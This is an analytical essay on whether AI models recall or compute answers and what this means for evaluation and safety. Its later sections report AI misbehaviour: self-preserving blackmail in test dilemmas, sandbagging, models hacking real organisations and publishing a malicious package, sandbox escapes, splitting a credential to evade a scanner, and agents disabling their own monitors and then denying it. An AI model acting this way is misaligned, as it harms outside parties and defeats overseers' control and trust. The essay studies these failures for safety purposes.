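The Unique Games paper shows how reliability can differ between checked and unchecked work. Lean checked the proof, which is correct, but nothing checked the explanation or the references. Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that it was impossible to read without AI help, with citations that were "often irrelevant and confusing". The system solved one of the hardest problems in computer science but did poorly at explaining the proof and citing relevant work, which a careful graduate student could manage. A company could presumably train a model to write better papers, but it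 would need some way to judge them.

Mathematicians who use the models every day describe a similar unevenness. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, sees no reason to let a machine prove a minor lemma but not the main theorem, but finds that the models "still need considerable supervision". The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, put the gain in productivity at around 50% in October 2026. AI can often do in minutes what would have taken hours, dynomight explains, but it is good at some parts of the work and still pretty bad at others.

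When Idrissi gets a promising argument from one model, he asks two or three others to find mistakes in it. This saves time but doesn't show whether the argument is right, because the models' errors are not independent. If three models each missed 10% of mistakes independently, all three would miss only one mistake in a thousand, but if they always missed the same ones, that would rise to one in ten. So Idrissi also checks the argument himself. A mathematician can do this with a proof, but most people who ask a model about a contract or a symptom can't check the answer.

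## What models do internally when they recall and when they compute

Someone who can't check a model's answer has little to rely on except the model's own explanation, so it would help to know whether the model recalled the answer or worked it out. Researchers have investigated this by examining the internal workings of networks, tracing answers back to training documents, and altering the reasoning steps that models write. They understand tiny networks trained on a single task much better than the models people use. In both, recall and computation are harder to separate than those two terms suggest.

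### Adding on a clock

The best-understood case is a network that learned one kind of sum. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind language models, on addition modulo 113. Numbers wrap round after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network trained repeatedly on 30% of them. It soon got all of these right but still did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it started getting nearly all the others right. This delayed improvement is the grokking that Patel cited to Chollet.

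The researchers then worked out from the network's parameters how it was adding. It treats each number as a turn of a clock hand:

1. For each input *a*, it looks up cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the position of a hand that has turned through the angle *wa*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, so the hand is back where it started after 113 steps.
2. It combines the hands for *a* and *b* into one that has turned through both angles, using cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and the matching rule for sines.
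3. For every possible answer *c*, it turns the hand back by *wc* and computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This is 1 if *c* is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.
4. It does this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total.

With only one value of *k*, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. For 100 + 50 with *k* = 14, the right answer, 37, scores 1, but 45 scores 0.998. If the scores for all five values are added with equal weight, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4. When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network's output, it did no better than chance. Removing all the other frequencies improved its performance slightly.

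The network also changed more gradually than its scores did. For the first 1,400 passes, it only memorised. Over the next 8,000, it built the clock method, but its accuracy on unseen pairs hardly improved. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, when the network shed the memorised answers. Someone who tested it after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorised, even though the clock method was already largely in place.

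Chollet told Patel that grokking is "memorization plus regularization". In his account, a network first stores a table of questions and answers, and training then prunes the table until the network starts to generalise, because the shortest program that fits the data generalises best.

Chollet is right about the pressure to compress. The network loses its memorised answers because weight decay keeps shrinking the parameters, and it never grokked without weight decay or something similar. But it learned the clock algorithm while it still had the memorised answers and lost them afterwards, so the algorithm doesn't look like a pruned version of them. Chollet's other claim, that such networks generalise only locally, holds up better here. This network can add any two of its input numbers modulo 113, but it can do nothing else, and it has no input for the number 113 itself.

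Other networks may do the same sums differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which changing the training settings produced a different mechanism. Researchers can also miss the method a network uses. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that a small transformer did modular multiplication by turning it into addition, as people used to do with tables of logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Earlier researchers had analysed modular multiplication with a tool suited to addition, so it seemed to need a messy mixture of all frequencies.

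### Wrong answers that depend on the right method

Computation replaced recall in the clock network, but Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found small networks in which recall depends on computation. In *Reason to Rote*, they put wrong answers in 5% of the training examples. A network could reproduce these answers only by memorising them, so the researchers could see what it did when a memorised answer differed from the one the correct method gives.

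One task was adding four-digit numbers, with 40,000 training sums. Each wrong answer differed from the true one in every digit. For example, 3012 + 2473 is 5485, but the network might be trained on 7143. The other task used facts about invented people. If Adam's mentor is Drew, and Drew has a crush on Helen, then the answer to "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" is Helen. To work this out, a network has to identify Drew first, but it doesn't need to do so if it has memorised a wrong answer to the whole question.

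By step 4,000 of training, the addition network gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had been trained only on wrong answers to them. After step 5,000, it began to learn those wrong answers. By the end it reproduced them almost perfectly and still solved new sums. In grokking, by contrast, memorisation comes first, and Du and colleagues don't claim that either order is the rule.

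The network also kept computing the correct answers after it had memorised the wrong ones. The researchers read off the network's top answer at each layer. One layer before the end, the first digit was correct for about half of the mislabelled sums and matched the memorised digit for only a tenth. At the last layer, it matched the memorised digit every time. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the network nearly always completed the correct answer.

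They then interfered with the networks in three ways:

- They erased the signal that identified the person in the middle, such as Drew. This hurt the network's answers to new questions most, but it also hurt its recall of memorised wrong answers, for which Drew should have been irrelevant.
- They disabled attention heads, the parts that carry information from one position in the text to another. In the addition network, disabling the heads that read the first digits badly damaged new sums and did less harm to recall. Disabling the heads that read the second digits damaged recall about as much and hardly affected new sums. The network therefore seems to spread a memorised answer over many clues instead of looking it up with a single key.
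- They replaced the activity of individual neurons with what it had been before the network memorised anything. One neuron normally responded to sums between 7,000 and 9,000. For 3536 + 4028, which is 7564, the network had memorised 6108, and it did so partly by reducing this neuron's response from 2.07 to 0.18 for that one sum. Undoing such changes throughout a layer removed much of the recall and left new sums almost untouched.

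So these networks store an exception as a small adjustment to a general method. This might also explain why, in the translation experiments, leaked sentences had no measurable effect in languages the model hardly knew, since it may have had no general method to adjust for those languages.

All of these networks are toy models. Du and colleagues saw the same two stages in a 500-million-parameter version of Qwen2.5, but they had erased its earlier training and taught it only addition. Leaked benchmark answers are also usually correct, so recall and computation would give the same answer, and a method that relies on them disagreeing couldn't tell them apart.

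Computation can also depend on recall. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) found that making a language model memorise individual facts more thoroughly raised its accuracy from 14% to 36% on questions that combine two facts. That was still far below the 95% it reached when both facts were in the prompt.

### Looking for memory in larger models

Nobody can yet explain a full language model as completely as the clock network. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead divided the parameters of OLMo-2 7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, by how widely the model uses them. To do this, they measured curvature, which is how sharply the model's error rises when the parameters move slightly in a given direction.

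A direction that supports a general skill matters a little for almost any text, while one used to recite a particular passage matters a lot for that passage and hardly at all for anything else. Suppose the first has a curvature of 1 on each of 10,000 passages, and the second has a curvature of 1,000 on one passage and 0 on the rest. Their average curvatures are 1 and 0.1, so the direction used for reciting is flatter on average.

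When the researchers removed the flattest directions, the model recited much less of its training text, but it also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. Logical reasoning survived and in some cases improved, and the model could still answer factual questions when the prompt contained the relevant text.

Flat directions are ones the model seldom uses, so arithmetic can rely on them without being done from memory. A general method like the clock would probably look flat too, because most text contains no sums. Merullo and colleagues say only that arithmetic relies on specialised directions, whether or not the model has memorised the individual sums. They place both arithmetic and factual recall on a continuum between reciting and reasoning. For example, a model has memorised that Paris is the capital of France, but can use the fact in sentences it has never seen.

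In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for recall inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This model had memorised much of MATH-500 and improved on it when researchers rewarded it at random. Yan and colleagues copied internal activity from the model trained with such rewards into the original model, one layer at a time, to see where this produced the right answers. Copying worked up to layer 20 and abruptly stopped working at layer 21. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of a memorised answer and that later layers adapt to it. They found no such pattern in a Llama model. By turning certain neurons up or down, they could also increase or reduce the Qwen model's advantage on contaminated problems.

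The neuron experiment is good evidence that Yan and colleagues found something the model uses on these problems, but it is less certain that all of it is memory. They counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards. Much of that improvement came from learning to handle the chat format, so the model may have been able to solve some of these questions before the training. The evidence for layers 18 to 20 in particular is also weak, because copying earlier layers worked well too.

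If recall had a clear internal signature, people could build a detector for it. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Hong and colleagues in which a single direction in a model's internal activity separated questions that need reasoning from questions that need facts. It then examines whether that direction stays the same when the model is trained further. If the direction changes, a detector built for one version could fail on the next. Word-for-word recitation may also involve more than one mechanism. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) found that the parts of a network that start a recitation can also continue it, while other parts can only continue it.

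### Which documents an answer depends on

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied the training data instead of the network. They estimated how much each of 5 million training documents contributed to the answers given by two of Cohere's commercial Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

The direct way to measure this would be to retrain the model without a document and see what changes, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. The researchers estimated the result with an influence function:

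influence of document *x* = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, θ).

Here θ is the model's parameters, *L* is its error on the document, *f* is the log-probability of the answer, and *H* describes the curvature of the training error. The last term gives the direction in which the document pushed the parameters, *H*⁻¹ determines how far they would have moved, and the first term shows whether that movement made the answer more likely. As a check, the researchers removed the most influential documents from one model's fine-tuning data and retrained it. Its accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

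Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points. For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, it appeared 7.4% of the time for the smaller model and never for the larger, and the influential documents mostly showed how to do that kind of problem. Text or code explaining how to calculate a slope was in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question usually influenced the answers to the others, even when the numbers changed, whereas the influential documents for factual questions mostly differed from one question to the next.

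The 5 million documents are a small sample of the training data, so the models could have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the answers to many of the arithmetic steps were in the sample but had little influence. This is a good reply for arithmetic, where they found answers to steps for 13 of 20 questions, but a weaker one for slopes and equations, where they found answers to only three steps in total. They also left out fine-tuning, and they accept that models can still retrieve answers that appear often enough in the data.

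These models apparently answered easy mathematical questions much as a pupil applies a formula to new numbers. Chollet would count this as memory, while *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) counts it as generalising.

### Whether the written steps show how the model got there

Reading a model's chain of thought is much easier than examining what happens inside the model. Several experiments suggest that the steps can be useful without being a record of how the model reached its answer, though they often look like one.

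Quanta Magazine reports that irrelevant steps did no harm in Kambhampati's laboratory, and that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought in a 2024 study at New York University. Extra tokens of any kind let a network do more computation before it answers. In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps in large open models had minimal effect on their answers to benchmark mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps barely lowered performance.

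The last finding could also have innocent explanations. A step that makes no difference to the answer may still be real computation if it checks the result, as when someone adds up a bill twice. Benchmark questions may also be easy enough that the model doesn't need to write much down.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), Puduppully, Iyer, Kambhampati and colleagues used problems where a program can check every step. For example, a problem might give the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs in each manatee, then ask how many organs there are in each marsh. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. The models differed only in the written steps they trained on. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

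| Steps in the training data | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Steps from a different problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No steps | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

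The model trained on steps from other problems wrote irrelevant steps every time and still got 82% of the familiar problems right. The model that wrote no steps did slightly better, so the irrelevant steps weren't helping, and both models must have solved the shorter problems internally. Writing useful steps mattered a great deal on problems too long to solve internally. On those, both models did little better than always answering zero, while the model with correct steps still got most of them right.

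Even the model trained only on correct steps sometimes wrote invalid ones. Its correct answers had invalid steps 0.5% of the time on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% of the time on problems with 23. About half of the invalid solutions at 23 operations, or roughly one in six correct answers, had no errors in form or arithmetic and went wrong only by using a quantity that the problem didn't call for. Some of the errors are minor, as when two quantities happen to be equal and the model names the wrong one.

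Such models leave out calculations the question doesn't need, which is a reason to think they plan ahead. The researchers also tested this evidence by asking about a quantity earlier in the chain, whereas in training the question had always been about the last one. The model sometimes carried on towards the last quantity anyway. It included unnecessary steps in 3.7% of its correct solutions with 20 operations, up from 0.4%, and in 9.6% when the problems contained more irrelevant information. Habit therefore explains only part of what looked like planning, since more than 90% of the correct solutions still had no unnecessary steps.

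A chain of thought doesn't reliably show how a model reached its answer. The model may write invalid steps but compute the answer internally, or write valid steps that it didn't follow, such as the pairing trick for adding the numbers from 1 to 100. Developers often reward models for a correct final answer in the right format without checking the steps. This training favours text that helps the model reach the answer, whether or not the text describes how the model got there. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that the chances of this training producing faithful explanations were "not very high".

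Researchers have to change a step to find out whether a model used it, and then see whether the answer changes accordingly. If a model adding the numbers from 1 to 100 writes that there are 50 pairs and somebody alters this to 40, a model that relies on the step should answer 4,040, while one that remembers the total may still write 5,050. Outsiders can run this test on open models but not on the strongest ones. OpenAI has not published the raw chains of thought of its reasoning models since it introduced them in 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy.

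## Whether safety can be assumed while memorisation is ignored

People who say that models remain safe may mean that models have caused no serious harm so far, or that they will behave acceptably in situations nobody has tested. Anyone can check the first claim against the record, but the second is a prediction about how models generalise beyond the cases developers trained and tested them on. Anyone who relies on the second claim to argue that generalisation hardly matters has already assumed that good behaviour generalises. The argument that models keep improving is similarly circular, since memorisation may have raised the scores it relies on.

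A clean record supports some predictions, but only about more tasks of the same kind. If a model has done 3,000 tasks without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm on such tasks is probably below 1 in 1,000, because at that rate there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none. But if a company then gives the model access to its bank account, the 3,000 tasks put no limit on how often the model will misuse the money.

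If models were assumed to behave well everywhere, memorisation would matter much less, but only because that assumption already covers every unfamiliar situation. Skill and restraint can also generalise separately. A model might still program well in a new setting but stop asking permission, and a more capable model would then be more dangerous.

### Errors in opposite directions

Contamination makes a capability test overstate what a model can do. A model that has memorised the solution to a hacking exercise will look more dangerous than it is, and more useful to a company that wants to test its own defences. The developer may then restrict it more than necessary, which is wasteful but cautious. Contamination of a safety test gives false reassurance, because a model trained on near copies of the test may behave well on the test and badly elsewhere.

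Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of unfamiliar scenarios. If 90% of the scenarios in a safety test closely resemble examples in its training data, and it always behaves well on those, it will misbehave in only 2% of the test. A developer whose limit for release was 5% would release this model.

Memorisation aside, a low score on a test of dangerous skills isn't always reassuring either, because a model may do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could do this undetected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors.

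### Practising the test or learning the reasons

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this behaviour in Claude 4 mainly to gaps in its safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary conversation, and the restraint Claude learned there didn't fully carry over to the dilemmas, where it acted on its own and could use tools such as email.

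The researchers then compared several kinds of extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 by testing whether each version would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Anthropic had finished the model's pretraining before it published the original scenarios, so the pretraining data can't have included them.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
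| Near copies of the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Near copies, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

Training on near copies of the test helped surprisingly little when the examples only showed an assistant resisting temptation. It helped much more when the assistant also explained its values. Training on conversations in which the user, rather than the model, faced the dilemma and the model gave advice worked as well as the largest set of near copies, with about one twenty-eighth of the data.

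The kinds of training also differed in how widely their effects generalised. The model trained on advice did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on near copies of the test can suppress the behaviour there without reducing misalignment much in general, which makes the remaining misalignment harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such scenarios.

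The comparison between those two released models is weak evidence because they also differed in other ways. The experiments on Sonnet 4 are better controlled. In them, another copy of Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the company's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. So it wasn't enough for the model to practise discussing ethics, but the experiments don't fully show whether the rewriting helped by giving better reasons or just better answers.

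Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in related experiments the benefits of such documents persisted after later reinforcement learning. The researchers checked whether models had learned to recite the constitution without acting on it. Models that remembered more of the text also did better on open questions about values and on the blackmail test. This is encouraging, though more training could have improved recall and behaviour separately. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so they hadn't fully adopted the character they could describe.

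The pattern also appears in models other than Claude. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers taught two open Qwen models a specification of how they should behave, then trained them on demonstrations of good behaviour. Misalignment fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training on demonstrations with written reasoning, without first teaching the specification, left it at 48% and 14%. Teaching the specification alone was also much less effective than combining the two, so the results don't support replacing demonstrations with principles.

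These studies still measure success mainly on a few kinds of temptation, and good results on those do not rule out misbehaviour in other situations. After companies had improved their models' behaviour on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic tested a broader range of simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a change to code, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who was acting for them.

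OpenAI tests whether safety training generalises to new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round that training. In one set of tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half of the prompts came from an attacking program that had supplied no training data. Astra refused most of them. Earlier models did worse, partly because the attackers had designed their prompts to defeat those models. But Astra also improved against attackers that adapted to its answers and were quite different from those used in training. This is good evidence that, at least for jailbreaks, safety training can generalise beyond the examples it used.

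### When the model recognises a test

The evaluation awareness that led Claude to look up BrowseComp answers can also distort the results of a safety test, even one that no model has seen before. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. Researchers will measure a rate of 5.5% if it recognises half of the tests, and 1.9% if the next version recognises 90% of them. The model will appear almost three times safer, although its behaviour in real use has not changed.

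Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve this problem, because a model can detect that a situation looks staged even if that situation wasn't in its training data. More realistic tests should help, but it's hard to know when they are realistic enough.

Researchers can check a model's chain of thought for signs that it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI measures how often models write about being graded, rewarded or monitored, which it calls "metagaming". Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI revised it to stress that this measure covers only what the model writes down. According to the newsletter Transformer, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve mathematics problems that take an expert about half an hour without writing any reasoning. In another test, researchers told models to answer one question while reasoning about something else, and only Astra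 managed it. If Astra's chain of thought rarely mentions testing, Astra may rarely suspect a test, or it may rarely write its suspicions down.

OpenAI also compared Astra with its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks from OpenAI employees, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is probably better evidence than a test designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, because the tasks resemble normal work. But the simulation covers only programming, and according to the revised system card, an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

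The example above assumes that a model behaves better when it suspects a test, but a model may behave worse if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

### Claude on the real internet

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described how Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. Anthropic later found a fourth case from January, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. In each test, a model had to retrieve secret text from a target in a fictional scenario. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

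In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into a security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, as they often wrote in their chains of thought. It withdrew that explanation in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It now blames recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

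Researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could detect that it was on the real internet by showing separate copies of the model the output of each of its actions, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of these outputs as signs of a real system. During the incident, the original model clearly identified only 1% as signs of a real system. It described another 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the rest were real.

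The researchers also restarted the model just before it committed to publishing the package, and changed the evidence it saw. When there were stronger signs that the system was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It still took actions outside the test environment about 45% of the time, as before. It stopped publishing the package by the original route only when it was explicitly told that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of runs.

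Reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch made it stop 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The model could follow the instruction, but its own recent activity soon influenced it more than the reminder did.

In another case, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original outcome was partly luck. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly wrote that its target was real but assumed that the target was part of the exercise. When asked who had authorised the attack, it admitted every time that nobody had. An early version of Claude Opus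 4.6 made its task impossible and then tried to abandon it, but the command to stop didn't work.

These incidents don't suggest that the models could only repeat what they had memorised. Mythos 5 took over 1,800 actions, and when one way of registering an account failed, it looked for another. Its skills generalised well to a situation nobody had planned. It also had the knowledge to recognise a real system, since copies of the same model could usually recognise one.

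Mythos 5's restraint failed to generalise, and the model may have applied one habit from training too widely. Many of Anthropic's training tasks use imitation websites. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying, correctly, that the site was fake. Anthropic suggests that training on so many simulations may have biased its models towards assuming they are in one when they are unsure.

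This can't explain Opus 4.7, which correctly identified its target as real. It also doesn't fully explain Mythos 5, which tried to escape restricted environments in 59% of runs on simulated programming and data tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. Anthropic suspects that models differ in this respect mainly because of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards in ways its developers didn't intend. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked a simulated company in 38% of runs, while none of the released models did. But Anthropic found no single root cause of the biased reasoning. A configuration error probably exposed a failure of safety training to generalise, and flawed training tasks may have made that failure worse.

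Some evidence suggests that better training would have helped. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, rewarding the model only if it accepted failure. It released a version trained without these tasks, partly because employees found that version more usable, and now calls the decision a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers trained a version on a broader set of such tasks and graded how biased its reasoning was in simulated scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10. It averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

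Anthropic's pre-release tests had missed the problem because none of them combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution, as its new tests do. In 150 runs of a simulated version, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing that the environment was fake. This time they were right, so the test can't show how often they would make the same mistake on the real internet. Anthropic also warns that the rates are probably too high, because the program running the test is designed to provoke misbehaviour.

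### Monitoring, limited permissions and gradual release

A defender of memorisation can reply that nobody needs to predict a model's behaviour in every situation. A bank doesn't know everything a new cashier would do, so it limits how much money the cashier can move, checks the till and adds responsibilities gradually. Developers could do the same with models.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that got around its restrictions. The model, which had disproved the unit distance conjecture, was also working on other tasks inside the company. OpenAI told it to post some results only on an internal chat service, but the task instructions said to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it from outside systems, and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had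 given up. On another occasion, a scanner blocked the model from using a security credential, so it split the credential in two and put it back together later.

Only a limited group was using the model, under monitoring, so OpenAI noticed these problems and paused access. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions instead of single ones. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour and missed only minor cases. This is a bit like retesting pupils on questions they have already gone over, so the renewed use without a serious failure is better evidence, although it has lasted only several weeks.

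Evidence from the evaluator METR also supports the defender. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases that involve both overreach and deception, five of which could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent in the listed incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all.

In October 2026, however, OpenAI disclosed two cases of agents interfering with their own monitoring. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), a GPT-6.1 Sol agent told not to send chat messages switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent disabled its own monitor while reusing code from another project, then denied this to the programmer. OpenAI couldn't say whether the agents were following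 instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. The first would be a failure to see what an instruction didn't cover, while the second would be a bad disposition that became more dangerous as the agent's skills generalised better.

Monitors also have to catch behaviour nobody anticipated. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI case, because the model's chain of thought led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers hid the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about half. Monitoring therefore still requires generalisation, because the monitor itself has to recognise unfamiliar kinds of harm.

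Other monitors did better. Anthropic reports that its newest ones reliably catch these behaviours, but it built them to detect escapes from test environments. Its older safeguards give a fairer test because it did not design them for this failure. Filters against hacking would have blocked all three main incidents, but the company had switched them off for the tests, as is usual when testing hacking skills. A separate safeguard for programming agents would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's.

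Limiting what a model can access makes safety depend less on predicting its behaviour. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. But such limits can fail too, as when OpenAI's model escaped its sandbox. They also conflict with the reason for ignoring memorisation, which is that models will do nearly everything people want done. An agent that can't send email, spend money or change code is safer, but it can't take over most office jobs. As its owner removes these limits, its safety depends more on how it behaves in situations nobody has tried.

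Gradual release helps most when the early failures are small and somebody notices them quickly. The post on GitHub met both conditions. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of the newly disclosed incidents critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. A company can't use a failure it hasn't found to decide whether to expand access. And if the first serious failure could do permanent damage, the company needs good reason to expect safe behaviour before the model is able to cause that damage.

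## Which decisions depend on telling recall from generalisation

A company that gives a model access to its bank account needs to know how the model behaves in untested situations, but most people who use test scores make smaller decisions. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes two uses of a score. A developer can use it as a compass to see whether a new version is better than the last, which only requires the direction of the change in score to be right. A regulator who uses it as a certificate that a system is ready needs the level of the score to be right too. A developer who misreads a score usually just wastes a training run, while a system certified too early harms users who had no part in testing it.

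Whether it matters that a score comes from recall depends in the same way on what somebody wants to do with it.

### Automating a stable task

Suppose an insurance company wants a model to process claims. The model gets 98% of familiar claims right and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If 2% of the claims are unfamiliar, its overall success rate is

0.98 × 98% + 0.02 × 50% = 97%.

If 20% are unfamiliar, it is

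0.80 × 98% + 0.20 × 50% = 88%.

The model would make about 3 mistakes per hundred claims in the first case and nearly 12 in the second. It would score 98% in both cases on a benchmark of familiar claims, and adding more questions of the same kind would only measure the 98% more precisely. To predict the real success rate, the company also needs to know how well the model handles unfamiliar claims and how often they will come up. How often they come up depends on the company's own work, so a public benchmark can't measure it.

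When the work is stable, ignoring memorisation makes little difference. If 2% of claims are unfamiliar, a model that failed on all of them would still get 96% of claims right overall. If 20% are unfamiliar, replacing the original model with one that gets 90% of them right would raise overall success from 88% to 96%, although both models would have the same benchmark score. A company can move from the first situation to the second without noticing, for example when it starts selling a new type of policy.

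Models can perform much better on familiar problems than on unfamiliar ones. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Models did between 32% and 62.5% better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones. Some of this gap may not come from recall, because common problems also tend to be easier.

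Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director doesn't know that the model may have seen some of the problems in training, or that OpenAI has since disowned the benchmark. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail, including checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner part of the test. This would help, but the cleaner score would still be based on somebody else's bug reports. The director would learn more by giving the model last month's bugs from the company's own software and having engineers mark the results.

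### Ranking models

Someone who only has to choose between models can tolerate inflated scores if the inflation doesn't change the models' order. Suppose one model gets 70% of unseen questions right and another gets 60%. If both have memorised the same 40% of the test, they will score 82% and 76%, so the better one still scores higher. If only the weaker one has memorised that 40%, it will score higher, by 76% to 70%.

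Image-recognition models kept nearly the same ranking when researchers changed the data. Koyejo cites a 2019 study in which Recht and colleagues built a new test for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the old test, but their order hardly changed. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes ImageNot, a collection of noisy web data as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible. Researchers trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

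Those models were all trained on the same data. Language model developers each choose their own training data, so a worse model "may have simply crammed better for the test", as Hardt puts it.

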